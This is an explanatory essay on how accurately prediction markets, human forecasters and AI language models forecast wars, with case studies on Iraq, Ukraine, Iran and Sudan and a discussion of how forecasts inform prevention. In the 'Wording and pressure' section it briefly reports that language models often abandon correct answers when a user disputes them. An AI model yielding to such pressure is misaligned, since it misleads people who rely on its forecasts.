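Whether people trade on a market or state a probability affects accuracy less than one might expect. *How accurate are forecasts on geopolitical events from human collectives?*, by Strijbis, Bucher and Volpi, describes a Good Judgment Project experiment that randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to do one or the other on 261 questions. Market prices were more accurate than the simple average of stated probabilities but less accurate than a carefully weighted average.

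### The market in Saddam Hussein's removal

TradeSports, an Irish betting exchange with many customers on Wall Street, let people bet on whether Saddam Hussein would be removed from power. It began offering these contracts in the autumn of 2002, as American threats against Iraq grew (CNN/Money, 2003). Each contract paid $10 if he was no longer Iraq's leader by a certain date and nothing otherwise. Zitzewitz, an economist who studied the market, told IEEE Spectrum (*Toward A Bettor Future*, 2003) that about $1.5 million changed hands before the war. In the summer of 2003, the Pentagon cancelled plans for its own Middle East market.

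*What Do Financial Markets Think of War in Iraq?* (Leigh, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2003) concluded that the market price was a reasonable estimate of the chance of war. The price reacted sensibly to major news and had a correlation of 0.88 with the odds of an invasion that the journalist William Saletan published in Slate. Saletan didn't know the market existed, although traders may have been reading him. The paper also found no simple trading rule that would have made money. But a price can respond quickly to news and still be wrong, and the paper's data ended on 6 February 2003, six weeks before the war began.

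Traders correctly judged that Saddam Hussein would probably be removed by the end of June 2003. The contract's price implied a 75% chance in early February and 77% on 19 February, according to The American Spectator's *War Party*. The invasion began a month later, and Baghdad fell on 9 April.

Traders correctly predicted that Saddam Hussein would fall, but for a few days in March 2003 they were too confident that it would happen by the end of that month. The Las Vegas Sun reported that the contract for his removal by then began at around 60% in September 2002 and fell to about 25% as Iraq agreed to admit weapons inspectors. It was at 19% when the bombing started on 19 March, then rose to 88% as traders bet that the government would collapse within days. By 27 March it had dropped to about 10%. On the same day, traders gave Saddam about a two-thirds chance of being gone by the end of April,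 which was a good forecast, as he lost power that month.

### Russia's invasion of Ukraine

Forecasters gave clearer warning of the Russian invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Metaculus' *Ukraine Conflict* lists the community's probabilities that Russia would invade during the year: 35% on 12 December 2021, 52% on 18 January, 65% on 12 February and 75% on 19 February. Strijbis and colleagues cite a prediction-market probability of 43% that The Economist published on 1 January. The last crowd forecast on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's site was 89%.

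These are impressive numbers for a rare event. Even the December forecast was well above Rao's base rate of about 19% for crises that open with non-violent military moves, and many commentators thought an invasion less likely than Metaculus did. But the forecasters had unusual help from American officials, who had spent months publicly warning of an attack on the basis of secret intelligence. A crowd that took those warnings seriously could do well without finding out anything for itself.

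More sophisticated methods did not always do better. *900 forecasters on whether Russia will invade Ukraine* reports that in February, when Metaculus's weighted forecast of an invasion was 65%, the simple median of its users' forecasts was 79%. Real money didn't help much either. Insight Prediction, a market where people traded nearly $400,000 on whether Russia would invade, stood at only 78% on the eve of the invasion. *Mantic Monday 3/21/22* (2022), a post about prediction markets on the blog Astral Codex Ten, quotes Insight Prediction's founder apologizing for doing worse than Metaculus and the experts.

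Forecasts of how the war would go were much worse. As late as 11 February, Metaculus users gave only an 8% chance that Russian troops would enter Kyiv in 2022. Once the invasion began, they overestimated Russia's chances of taking the city. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 3/14/22* (2022) reports that they put the chance of Kyiv falling by April at 69% on 28 February and 14% two weeks later. Users of Manifold, a play-money market, put the chance at 54% on a similar question. On Polymarket, the price of a contract on Volodymyr Zelensky still being president on 22 April fell as low as 12%, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Ukraine Warcasting*. Kyiv did not fall, and Zelensky stayed in office.

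These errors should count as roughly one mistake, because they all rested on the belief that Ukraine's army would quickly collapse. They also show that pooling forecasts does little to correct an error when most of the forecasters share the same wrong assumption. The crowd corrected itself within two weeks, but that was too late to help someone deciding on 28 February whether to flee Kyiv.

### Surprise attacks

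The Ukraine crisis built up in public for months, but the Hamas attack on Israel on 7 October 2023 did not. Forecasting sites can only warn of events that someone has thought to ask about. Strijbis and colleagues ran a real-money market on world events that autumn and compared it with questions on two forecasting sites. The comparisons dated 15 September, three weeks before the attack, include a war between China and Taiwan, Russian use of nuclear weapons and an American ban on TikTok, but none concerns Israel or Gaza.

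Forecasters would probably have missed Hamas's October 2023 attack on Israel even if someone had asked them about the possibility. Rocket fire from Gaza was common, but a raid that killed about 1,200 people in a day had no close precedent in the conflict, and Hamas hid its preparations well enough to surprise Israeli intelligence. A forecaster who relied on the base rate and the news would have had good reason to give such an attack a very low probability. Surprises like this can also leave a forecaster's published record unchanged, because a Brier score includes only questions that somebody asked.

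People inside the attacking governments know about a planned military strike, such as the US-Israeli attack on Iran on 28 February 2026, before it happens. If any of them trade, a market price can be accurate because it reflects what they know. That accuracy is not evidence of how well the other traders can forecast.

### How well calibrated are geopolitical markets?

Most research on market accuracy concerns elections. Strijbis and colleagues ran what they describe as the first test of a real-money market on a range of geopolitical events. The test had three rounds between early 2023 and mid-2024, with about 300 traders in each round and 55 events in total. Each trader received €10 to start with and could keep any winnings.

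The market's Brier scores were low, mostly between 0.04 and 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, and close to 0.01 near the end of each round. Low scores were easy to get, though, because many of the events were unlikely. The market was better at ranking events than at estimating their probabilities, which it overestimated by around 10% on average. On 31 January 2023, for instance, it gave a 16% chance that Russia would detonate a nuclear device in Ukraine by the end of July.

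Such high prices persist partly because correcting them rarely pays. Suppose a contract on a coup within a year costs 5 cents, and a trader is sure the true chance is 1%. Betting against the coup costs 95 cents for an expected profit of 4 cents, a return of about 4% after a year. A savings account might pay as much. A market price of a few percent is therefore a poor guide to whether the real risk is 5% or close to zero.

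The researchers also compared their market with Metaculus and Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site that grew out of the Good Judgment Project. Across the 24 forecasts they list, the market scored 0.046 and the sites 0.073 (lower is better). But about two-thirds of that gap comes from one run-off election in Argentina, which the researchers counted twice, once for each candidate.

Only five of the 24 forecasts were about violence: one on riots in the United States, two on fighting between China and Taiwan, and two on Russian use of nuclear weapons. None of these events happened. The market gave them an average chance of 12% and scored 0.023, while the sites gave them 10% and scored 0.013 (lower is better). The sites did slightly better, but a forecast of 0% every time would have beaten both. These five forecasts cannot show whether the market or the sites would have predicted a war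 that did happen.

### What limits accuracy

Forecasts of more distant events are less accurate. In the IARPA tournament, superforecasters' error scores were more than three times as high in a question's first week as in its last, even though most questions covered less than a year. When participants gave a forecast of 100% in the first fifth of a question's life, they were right only about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% in the last fifth. Forecasts improve partly because less remains to be predicted as a question nears its end. A person deciding whether to move their family needs the early, less accurate forecast.

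Forecasters of war also have few past cases to learn from. The Good Judgment Project's participants got regular scores on dozens of questions a year, and such feedback helps weather forecasters and bridge players become well calibrated. Someone who specialises in wars between major powers might wait a lifetime for one to happen. They can learn from smaller crises, but then the forecast depends on how closely those crises resemble such wars.

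Secrecy limits how well anyone outside the small group deciding whether to attack can predict what it will do. Forecasters can see troops gathering at a border, but governments gather troops both to invade and to bluff, and a bluffing government tries to look as if it will invade. Better intelligence can sometimes help forecasters tell the two apart. Months ahead, though, even good intelligence may not reveal whether a leader will invade, because the leader may not have decided.

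## How well do AI language models forecast conflict?

By late 2026, the best AI forecasting systems were about as accurate as top human forecasters on questions about world events in general. Their accuracy on violence is much less certain, because the main tournaments report a single score for all topics, and most studies of conflict tested old models and gave them little information.

### AI systems against superforecasters

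The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a continuing test that asks AI systems for probabilities of future events. Some questions come from forecasting sites and prediction markets such as Metaculus and Polymarket. A program writes the rest from databases, including ACLED's records of political violence. In 2025, the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* gave GPT-4.5, the best model tested, a Brier score of 0.101, against 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). If the trend in model scores continued, AI would match superforecasters in late 2026.

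AI caught up slightly sooner. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from markets and forecasting sites. Those questions often concern one-off events, so looking up past data helps less. Cassi's system breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, discards irrelevant or outdated results and collects forecasts from several models. Another model then weighs their reasoning and gives the final probability.

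The comparison has a serious weakness because the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024. It uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with AI forecasts on later questions, and that adjustment becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to the parity claim on these grounds. Good Judgment has a stake in the argument because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute admits the problem and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026. The human lead was shrinking quickly. In April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* still reported a clear advantage for superforecasters on market questions, 80.3 to 75.8 on a scale where higher is better.

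Metaculus makes a fairer comparison, because people and bots answer the same questions at the same time and the bots can't see the people's forecasts. Each season, a team of ten professional forecasters competes against a team of the ten best bots. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the bots did worse. A score of −20 means, roughly, that the bots gave the actual outcome about a fifth less probability than the professionals did. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, lists the scores so far:

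| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The gap in the last two seasons is small enough to be chance. Nine of the ten professionals beat every bot in the spring. Only four did in the summer, so the best individual people still had an edge. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI agents held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus contest that August. De Neufville, a forecaster, had argued a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people, but he now thinks they are close. He also works with a company that makes AI forecasters.

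An ordinary assistant will probably give less accurate forecasts than these systems. Metaculus runs its own simple bots, each combining one model with a summary of recent news and a standard prompt. Only one of them, which used GPT-5.1, finished in the top 20 of 173 bots in spring 2026. Newer models would presumably improve both simple bots and elaborate systems.

Models that can't look anything up do much worse. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six models on 3,000 Polymarket questions, giving them only the wording of each question. On the more recent questions, four Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192. Always forecasting the overall share of questions that resolved "yes" would have scored 0.216, so the models did better than that, but not by much. Only 34 of the recent questions were about geopolitics. On those, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.102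 and the newer Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.229, worse than a small Qwen model from 2024 (0.149). With so few questions, a few unexpected outcomes can change the ranking, so these scores are weak evidence of which model to trust on a war.

A system could get strong overall results on ForecastBench or Metaculus and still be poor at predicting coups, because both also cover other subjects. ForecastBench has questions about share prices and economic statistics, and Metaculus has questions about car sales and stock-market listings.

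### Remembering the answer

Testing a language model on past wars is difficult because its training text may include the outcomes. Companies train each model on text written up to a certain date, called its training cutoff. If that text includes reports of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the model may give the invasion a 95% chance only because of those reports. Researchers call this problem leakage. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) cites an earlier experiment showing that telling a model to pretend it doesn't know the outcome does not solve the problem.

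Researchers can avoid this problem by asking about events after the model's training cutoff, which the training data can't describe. Asking about events that haven't happened yet is even safer. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, says this removes any risk of training contamination from ForecastBench.

However, the questions must resolve after the training cutoff of every model tested. Li, Li and Cong treated questions that resolved after June 2025 as new to the models, but they list Claude Sonnet 4.6's cutoff as January 2026. Its training data may therefore include some of the outcomes it was asked to predict.

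Web search can also reveal an outcome that the model never saw in training, so the model can read the answer instead of forecasting it. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) gives the example of a question on whether Israel and Iran would break their ceasefire by 11 July 2025. According to the model's research summary, which dated from October 2025, both sides had violated the ceasefire within hours and the question would have resolved "yes".

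Even a little leakage matters when scores are close. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of earlier analyses, discusses a system that scored 0.108 on past ForecastBench questions, against 0.111 for superforecasters. The system's developers found leaks in 1.65% of search results. If a leak reduced the squared error from 0.16 to zero on one question in fifty, the average score would improve by 0.0032, slightly more than the system's lead of 0.003.

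A later training cutoff is an advantage even when no outcome leaks. FutureSearch, a company that tests forecasting models, points out that a model trained closer to the date of a question knows the recent news better, so it may search more effectively. This also helps people who use the model, but it makes models with different cutoffs harder to compare.

### Forecasts during the Iran war

Li, Li and Zhou tested five models on the US-Israeli war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, after every model's training cutoff. They picked 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March, such as the opening strikes, Qatar's halt to gas production and the choice of a new supreme leader. For each moment they gave the models news articles published beforehand and asked three to five questions, 42 in all. Two researchers read every answer and recorded its probability. They then checked whether each event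 had happened by mid-March, when they wrote the paper.

On the day before the strikes, every model rated an American attack as likely. The probabilities, calculated from the paper's scores, were 75% for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash, 80% for Qwen 3.5, 85% for Kimi K2.5 and 90% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. These forecasts are hard to judge because the question had no deadline and the paper has no human forecasts or market prices for comparison. They look impressive given that American and Iranian negotiators were still talking in Geneva, but the news articles also contained forecasts. Qwen's reasoning on a later question cites a source who had put the chance of military action at 90%.

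The models' scores varied by type of question. The score is one minus the average gap between the forecast and the outcome, so a perfect forecaster gets 1 and someone who always says 50% gets 0.5.

| Type of question | Number of questions | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Economic effects | 9 | 0.79 |
| Outbreak of the war | 13 | 0.74 |
| Spread to new countries, weapons or targets | 13 | 0.67 |
| Politics and leadership | 7 | 0.67 |

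Li, Li and Zhou conclude that models are better at tracing economic consequences than at judging what leaders intend. That is plausible, but the economic questions may have been easier. One asked whether attacks on oil tankers and a refinery could make oil prices volatile, which few people would have doubted. The models did worst when nine countries were already involved and Israel had invaded Lebanon. Their average score was 0.55, barely better than always saying 50%, on questions about whether the war would draw in more countries, lead to ground operations by several of them or increase Iran's support for Hezbollah.

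The models also overestimated the chance of some dramatic events. After strikes damaged the Natanz nuclear site, Gemini gave a 95% chance that Iran would withdraw from its non-proliferation commitments, and even Claude, the most cautious, gave 66%. According to the paper, Iran had not done so. Qwen and Gemini put the chance that someone would use nuclear weapons at 15%, while Claude put it at 3%. In 2023, human traders similarly overestimated the chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons in Ukraine.

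The scoring method rewards overconfidence. A forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance can expect a score of 0.58 by saying 70%, but 0.70 by saying 100%. The Brier score doesn't have this flaw. GPT-5.4 had the lowest overall score, 0.63, perhaps partly because it gave more cautious probabilities than the other models. The researchers also chose the moments and questions after the war had begun, partly by asking people in the region what they remembered most vividly. This makes the questions more likely to be about things that happened, which favours models that predict escalation.

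There is also strong evidence of leakage, despite the care taken to avoid it. In answer to a question set on 28 February, before Iran had retaliated, Claude wrote that Iran had already fired missiles at American bases in five countries. It also named Mojtaba Khamenei as supreme leader, although the paper's timeline dates his appointment to 3 March. Claude then gave a 95% chance that Iran would retaliate. The supplied articles probably included later news, perhaps because websites update their stories. The answers quoted from the day before the strikes show no sign of leakage, but the researchers collected all the articles in the same way.

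The study shows that models can give a sensible account of a fast-moving war when provided with news about it. It is weak evidence of their accuracy because it covers only one war, and one early surprise could affect the answers to many of its questions.

### The same answer every month

The broadest test of language models on conflict, *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (Nemkova, July 2026), covers 22 countries. It gave Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o only a country's name and the dates of a 30-day period, and asked whether deaths there would rise above 130% of their recent level. Deaths rose that much in 132 of the 660 test cases.

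Nemkova compared the models with a logistic regression, a standard statistical method that turns a weighted sum of measurements into a probability. It used eleven measurements from the preceding month, such as the number of deaths and whether the last two weeks had been deadlier than the two before. It had no information about which country it was forecasting. In a second test, she gave the language models the number of violent events in each of three earlier months. The results are in F1, a score on which higher is better:

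| Method | F1 | F1 with event counts |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.402 | – |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.374 | 0.252 |
| GPT-4o | 0.333 | 0.168 |
| "Yes" every time | 0.333 | – |

F1 combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) with recall (the share of actual escalations that the forecaster caught):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 can be misleading, as Llama's results show in seven countries with little English-language news coverage, including Myanmar, South Sudan and Yemen. Llama's forecast was "yes" in all 210 cases, and deaths rose sharply in 53 of them. Its precision was therefore 53/210, or 0.252. Its recall was 1 because it missed none of the sharp rises, and its F1 was 0.403. That F1 is respectable by the standards of this test, even though forecasts that are always "yes" can't distinguish the months when deaths will rise sharply from the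 months when they won't.

The regression's F1 score in those seven countries was almost the same, 0.400, but its forecasts were much more useful. It raised about 117 alarms, of which 34 were correct. It missed 19 escalations but raised only about half as many false alarms as Llama. F1 doesn't reflect this difference because it leaves out correct predictions that violence won't rise.

GPT-4o made the opposite mistake in Belarus, Iran, Israel and Poland, where it answered "no" in all 120 cases and missed all five escalations, including Israel's in October 2023. Nemkova concludes that the models sort countries into violent and peaceful ones instead of forecasting what will change.

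She attributes the identical answers to uneven news coverage. Between 2020 and early 2026, English-language outlets published about 0.29 articles per violent event in Myanmar and 63.9 per event in Israel, a gap she puts at 224 times. A model trained mostly on English text has much less material about Myanmar to learn from. This could well make its forecasts worse, but her results don't show that it caused the identical answers. Llama also answered "yes" in all 30 cases from Ukraine, even though Ukraine was the subject of 1.1 million articles, more than any other country in the study. A simpler explanation is that a model given only a country's name will give roughly the same answer every time, because it has no information about what changed last month.

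The comparison also favors the regression, which had data on deaths up to the start of the forecast period. The language models had either no data or older event counts that didn't include the number of deaths. Both language models are also several generations old. Today's assistants can search for news of last week's fighting, so the study is a reason not to ask a model about conflict without recent information, but it doesn't show how well a current assistant would do with that information.

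### Whether more information helps

In Nemkova's study, adding event counts improved forecasts in some countries and worsened them in others. Without the counts, GPT-4o predicted escalation in all 30 cases for Myanmar. With them, it predicted escalation in only five, including all three where it occurred. In the Democratic Republic of Congo, it predicted six of seven escalations without the counts and none with them. A raw count is hard to interpret without knowing what is normal in that country, and the model had only three months of counts to compare.

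Giving models news has had similarly mixed results. *Do Large Language Models Know Conflict?* (Nemkova, Lingareddy and colleagues, 2025) tested how well GPT-4 and LLaMA-2 could forecast the next month's violence in five countries between 2020 and 2024. The models chose a label, such as "escalate" or "stable conflict", and estimated the number of deaths. They were tested both with only what they had learned in training and with the addition of a summary of news from the previous three months and weekly death counts.

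With the extra material, GPT-4's average error fell from 176 deaths a month to 97 for Iran, rose from 326 to 363 for Somalia, and barely changed for Sudan. This fits the idea that news helps most where there are many reporters. But the published tables seem to contain copying errors. GPT-4's scores for Ethiopia are identical with and without the extra material, and its scores for Israel with the material match LLaMA-2's scores for Israel without it. A model can also look accurate by repeating one answer. Without the extra material, GPT-4 chose the right label for Sudan 75% of the time, but its other scores are exactly what it would have got by choosing the same label every month.

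Asking a model to reconsider its answer doesn't help much either. In *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?* (August 2026), Nemkova and Indukuri asked Llama-3.3-70B to predict whether deaths would rise sharply in 310 cases from Ethiopia, Myanmar, Somalia, Sudan and Ukraine. They gave it conflict statistics, economic data, topics in the news and forecasts from two conventional algorithms. Llama's first answers had an F1 of 0.278, and asking it to reflect and revise raised that only to 0.296. Answering "yes" every time would have scored about 0.35, because deaths rose sharply in 21% of cases.

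A more structured method worked better. The model first named the kind of uncertainty it faced, such as conflicting sources or thin evidence, and then received an instruction for that kind. This raised the F1 score to 0.379. Much of the gain seems to have come from varying the instructions, since choosing the kind of uncertainty at random produced 0.338. In a test on 12 other countries, the method did no better than ordinary reflection.

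None of these methods improved the model's probabilities. The Brier score stayed at about 0.166, even after a statistical correction for overconfidence. Forecasting the base rate of 21% in every case would also have scored 0.166. The model's stated confidence therefore gave almost no information beyond the base rate, although its best yes-or-no answers had some value.

Nobody appears to have published the test that matters most for users, which would compare current models that have live search against both a simple statistical rule and human forecasters, on conflict questions alone. The tournament results suggest that such models would do far better than GPT-4o did with a country's name. But better reasoning may not be enough, because early-warning systems have a poor record on new wars and the models would face the same hidden plans and missing data.

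### Wording and pressure

A model can give incompatible forecasts when the same question is worded differently. On the day before the strikes on Iran, GPT-5.4 gave a 75% chance that the United States would attack. Asked separately whether the United States could put sanctions or diplomacy ahead of military action, it said 60%. Gemini's answers were 75% and 65%. A government can try diplomacy first and attack later, but it is hard to hold both views at once. Claude was more consistent, at 90% and 36%. The forecasts were less alarming when Li, Li and Zhou asked how the crisis would end. All the models predicted a fairly quick settlement and treated the military build-up mainly as a bargaining tactic.

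An easy check on a model's forecast is to ask for the probability that an event will happen and, in a new conversation, for the probability that it won't. If the answers add up to 130%, neither deserves much trust, though answers that add up to 100% can still be wrong.

Instructions that users never see can also shift a forecast. In its standard prompt for bots, Metaculus says that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. This is good advice for most questions and fits the low base rates of wars and coups, but it could make a bot slow to raise its forecast in the rare crisis that leads to war.

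Pressure from the user is another likely source of error. Language models often change an answer when someone disputes it, even if it was correct. A user who insists that war is coming, or demands an exact date for a strike, may therefore get a more alarming forecast without supplying new evidence. None of these conflict studies measured how much such pressure changes a probability. The results on self-reflection suggest that asking "Are you sure?" wouldn't make the forecast much better.

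### Copying the market

Some of the apparent skill of AI forecasters comes from market prices. ForecastBench shows entrants the current price or crowd forecast for its market questions, so a system can do well by repeating it. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked how many entrants improved on the number they were given. By 11 August 2026 the benchmark had tested 527 forecasters, and 442 had done worse than the price. After allowing for the number of comparisons, Dominus found that none had reliably beaten it. The two that came closest were a Cassi system and the superforecasters' median.

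Using a market price is often sensible, because the price may reflect information an AI assistant can't find. But repeating the price adds no independent evidence. If a user sees a 30% price on Polymarket and an assistant then says 32% after finding the same price, the user shouldn't count the two numbers as agreement between two forecasters. The assistant would also repeat the market's mistakes, such as when traders underestimated Zelensky's chances of staying in office in 2022. It should therefore say when its forecast is based on a market price.

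Copying market prices also makes an assistant look better at forecasting than it will be in places that traders ignore. A possible American attack on Iran attracts heavy betting and constant news coverage. For a question about violence in one district of the Central African Republic, there may be no price to copy and very little news to search.

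## Do conflict forecasts help prevent violence, or can they cause it?

Forecasts can help people escape violence, and may sometimes help prevent it, but only if someone acts on them. In the best-documented failures, governments received accurate warnings and did very little. A forecast could also provoke the violence it predicts, although there seems to be no well-documented case of a published forecast starting a war.

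### When a small probability is enough

Suppose a precaution costs C and avoids a loss of L if violence comes. Someone who takes it pays C either way. Someone who doesn't take it has an expected loss of p × L, where p is the probability of violence. The precaution is therefore worth taking when p × L is greater than C, which is the same as:

p > C / L

Suppose a family is deciding whether to leave a city for three months. Leaving would cost them $3,000 in rent, travel and lost wages. If they stayed and fighting reached the city, they could lose their home or their lives. No sum of money really captures that loss, but if they value it at $100,000, their threshold for leaving is a 3% chance of fighting. A 5% forecast is then a good reason to leave, even though they will probably return to an undamaged home.

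The 5% has to be the probability that war reaches the family's city. If it is the chance of war somewhere in the country, and a war would have a one-in-four chance of reaching their city, their own risk is only 1.25% and they should stay. They should also count the dangers of the journey as part of C. Cheaper steps have lower thresholds. If having valid passports would avoid a loss of $20,000, renewing them for $200 is worth it when the risk is above 1%.

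An aid agency can use the same rule. Say it can truck food into a town now for $200,000, but will need a $5 million airlift if it waits and fighting closes the road. Its threshold is 4%. If it acts on twenty separate forecasts of 5%, it will spend $4 million and, on average, avoid one $5 million airlift. About nineteen of the deliveries will look unnecessary afterwards. But the agency needs well-calibrated forecasts, because if the true risk in those towns was only 1%, it will have spent $4 million to avoid an average loss of $1 million.

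A warning that "tensions are high" doesn't help with this decision, because it could mean a 1% chance, in which case the agency should wait, or a 30% chance, in which case it should send the trucks today. Even experienced intelligence analysts often disagree about what such wording means, so the agency can't count on guessing correctly.

Much smaller probabilities can also justify action. The political scientist Idean Salehyan gives the example of a 0.01% chance that a terrorist will release a biological agent in New York and kill hundreds of thousands of people. If the attack would kill 200,000, the expected number of deaths is 20, enough to justify some precautions.

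The rule is much less helpful when the precaution is violent. Salehyan asks whether an 80% chance of a North Korean attack on the South would justify striking first, or whether the threshold should be 95% or 99%. A first strike would kill people for certain and probably start the war it was meant to avoid, so C (the harm done by acting) is enormous and L (the harm that acting would prevent) is smaller than it looks. Most of the people harmed would also have no say in the decision.

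### Acting before the violence

Aid agencies increasingly release money before a predicted disaster instead of after it, which they call anticipatory action. Anticipation Hub's *Anticipatory action reached 9.6 million people in 2025* (2026) reports that, across all types of hazard, agencies activated anticipatory action plans 146 times in 54 countries that year and released almost $120 million. Only a small fraction of the 262 plans active in 2025 dealt with conflict, according to Anticipation Hub's *From signals to systems*.

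One reason is that most plans depend on a fixed trigger. An agency can agree in advance to release money when a river forecast passes a certain level, but there is no equivalent measurement for a militia's intentions. Bond (2025), a network of British aid organisations, argues that fixed triggers suit predictable hazards better than conflict. The Start Fund, an emergency fund that aid agencies share, decides case by case instead. Start Network's *Anticipating Conflict* credits this approach with letting the fund respond to crises that develop unpredictably.

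The Danish Refugee Council is trying out a combination of statistical forecasts and local reports. A statistical model identifies districts where it projects an unusually large rise in the number of people fleeing. Local people then report signs that often come before violence, such as disrupted markets or more activity by armed groups. Their reports could help with timing, which statistical models predict poorly.

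In a pilot in Akobo, South Sudan, the council organised talks between communities before violence escalated further. Anticipation Hub's *Scaling Anticipatory Humanitarian Action for Displacement (AHEAD)* reports that the talks reduced violence, saved up to €6.6 for every euro spent and avoided up to €600,000 in costs. The result is encouraging, but both figures are upper limits from a single pilot and depend on an estimate of how many people would have fled without the talks.

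In a study of eight conflict-affected countries, the Danish Refugee Council found that households moved relatives and belongings in response to local warning signs, long before formal help arrived. But people without money or a safe destination often had to sell assets, borrow or eat less, and money for transport may help them more than a more accurate forecast.

### What prevention is worth

The economists behind conflictforecast.org have claimed much larger benefits from prevention. *The Urgency of Conflict Prevention* (Mueller, Rauh and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a dollar spent on prevention returns $26 to $75 in countries without recent violence, and up to $103 in high-risk countries with recent violence. The World Bank published an earlier estimate of $16 in 2018.

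The higher figures come from a simulation. The researchers use their forecasts to sort countries into stages of risk and estimate how likely a country is to move from one stage to another each quarter. In a simplified version with four stages, a country at very low risk has a 97% chance of staying there and a 2% chance of moving to high risk. A country in the most violent stage has to pass back through the high-risk stages before it can return to very low risk, and may relapse on the way. Preventing a first war is so valuable in the model partly because it also prevents later wars.

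Acting early is also cheaper. In the model, early measures such as building stronger institutions would cost $164 million a quarter for a country with Pakistan's population. Intervening in a full-scale war by deploying peacekeepers and disarming fighters would cost $9.45 billion.

The weak point is that Mueller and colleagues assume how well prevention works. They suppose that a policy shifts the chances of moving between stages by 10% toward peace. In support, they find that countries whose government finances turned out much better than forecast later had about 9% fewer conflict deaths than similar countries. They also assume that governments can start a policy within a quarter of a forecast, which many governments could not do. If prevention worked only a tenth as well as they assume, the lowest return would fall roughly tenfold, to about $2.60 per dollar. That would still be a good investment,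 but nobody has measured such a return in practice.

The estimates also don't measure how much of the benefit comes from the forecasts, because officials might have chosen many of the same countries without them. But forecasts may identify some countries that officials would otherwise overlook. 77% of the countries the researchers class as high-risk with recent violence were not on the list of fragile states that the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund use.

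### Warnings that governments ignored

In October 2025 the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group at war with Sudan's army, captured the city of El Fasher after besieging it for eighteen months. The UN's human rights office concluded that at least 6,000 people died in the first six days of the massacre that followed. Yale University's Humanitarian Research Lab, which studies satellite images of the war, thinks the toll for October and November may have reached 60,000.

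Raymond (2026), who runs the lab, says in *Written Testimony* to a British parliamentary committee that it gave more than two years' warning of the attack on El Fasher. In July 2023 he told members of the UN Security Council that an attack was likely and would lead to ethnic killings. He urged them to send a peacekeeping brigade from South Sudan within four months, before the dry season made the roads passable. The lab then briefed British officials more than two dozen times and published nearly 70 reports during the siege. Türk, the UN's human rights chief, also warned of a bloodbath. *International Community Has Clear Duty To Act* (Türk, 2025) counts more than 20 statements about the city in a year and calls the atrocities "foreseen and preventable".

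The lab was right about the place, the attackers and the victims, but less accurate about the timing. By November 2023 it had concluded that an assault was imminent, but the siege didn't begin until April 2024 and the city didn't fall until October 2025. On a forecasting site, a question posed in November 2023 about whether El Fasher would fall within a year would have resolved to no. But the delay gave governments more time to act, so the error in timing doesn't excuse them.

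The C/L rule helps explain why nobody sent troops. The people of El Fasher stood to lose almost everything, but foreign governments would have had to pay for the peacekeepers and risk their soldiers' lives. If a government counts only its own losses, L is so small that even a 95% forecast might not justify sending troops, and more accurate forecasts won't solve that problem.

The Satellite Sentinel Project, an earlier project in Sudan co-founded by the actor George Clooney, had the same experience. It published satellite evidence of military movements from late 2010. In a statement carried by The World (2017), the project complained that governments had ignored the warning it issued six weeks in advance about the disputed area of Abyei. Its analysts later concluded that informing officials and the public did not, by itself, appear to change how governments responded. Raymond, Davies and colleagues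 (2013) suggest two reasons in *While We Watched*. Officials had their own secret intelligence, and the project looked biased because its founders were campaigning against Sudan's government.

### How a forecast can change what it predicts

A forecast of war can affect the people who decide whether to fight. Researchers call this performative prediction. According to *Performative Prediction* (2023), the economist Oskar Morgenstern thought accurate economic forecasting was impossible because any forecast published with enough authority would change the economy it described.

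To see the problem, let g(p) be the probability of violence after someone publishes a forecast of p. If nobody reacts, g(p) is the same whatever the forecast. If people do react, the forecast is accurate only when:

p = g(p)

Later economists answered Morgenstern by showing that such a forecast exists as long as g is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never causes a sudden jump in the risk. Here are three invented examples:

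| Published forecast | Risk if warnings prompt prevention | Risk if warnings provoke violence | Risk if an agency acts only above 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 15% | 30% |
| 20% | 20% | 20% | 30% |
| 30% | 15% | 25% | 10% |

In the prevention example, the risk would be 30% without a forecast, and each percentage point in the forecast lowers the risk by half a point. In the provocation example, the risk would be 10% without a forecast, and each percentage point in the forecast raises the risk by half a point. A forecast of 20% is accurate in both examples because it brings the risk to 20%.

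No forecast is accurate in the last column. If the forecast is 20% or lower, the agency does nothing and the risk is 30%. If the forecast is higher, the agency intervenes and the risk falls to 10%. A single powerful decision-maker who follows the C/L rule creates this kind of jump in risk. When many decision-makers have different thresholds, the jumps are smaller and an approximately accurate forecast is easier to find.

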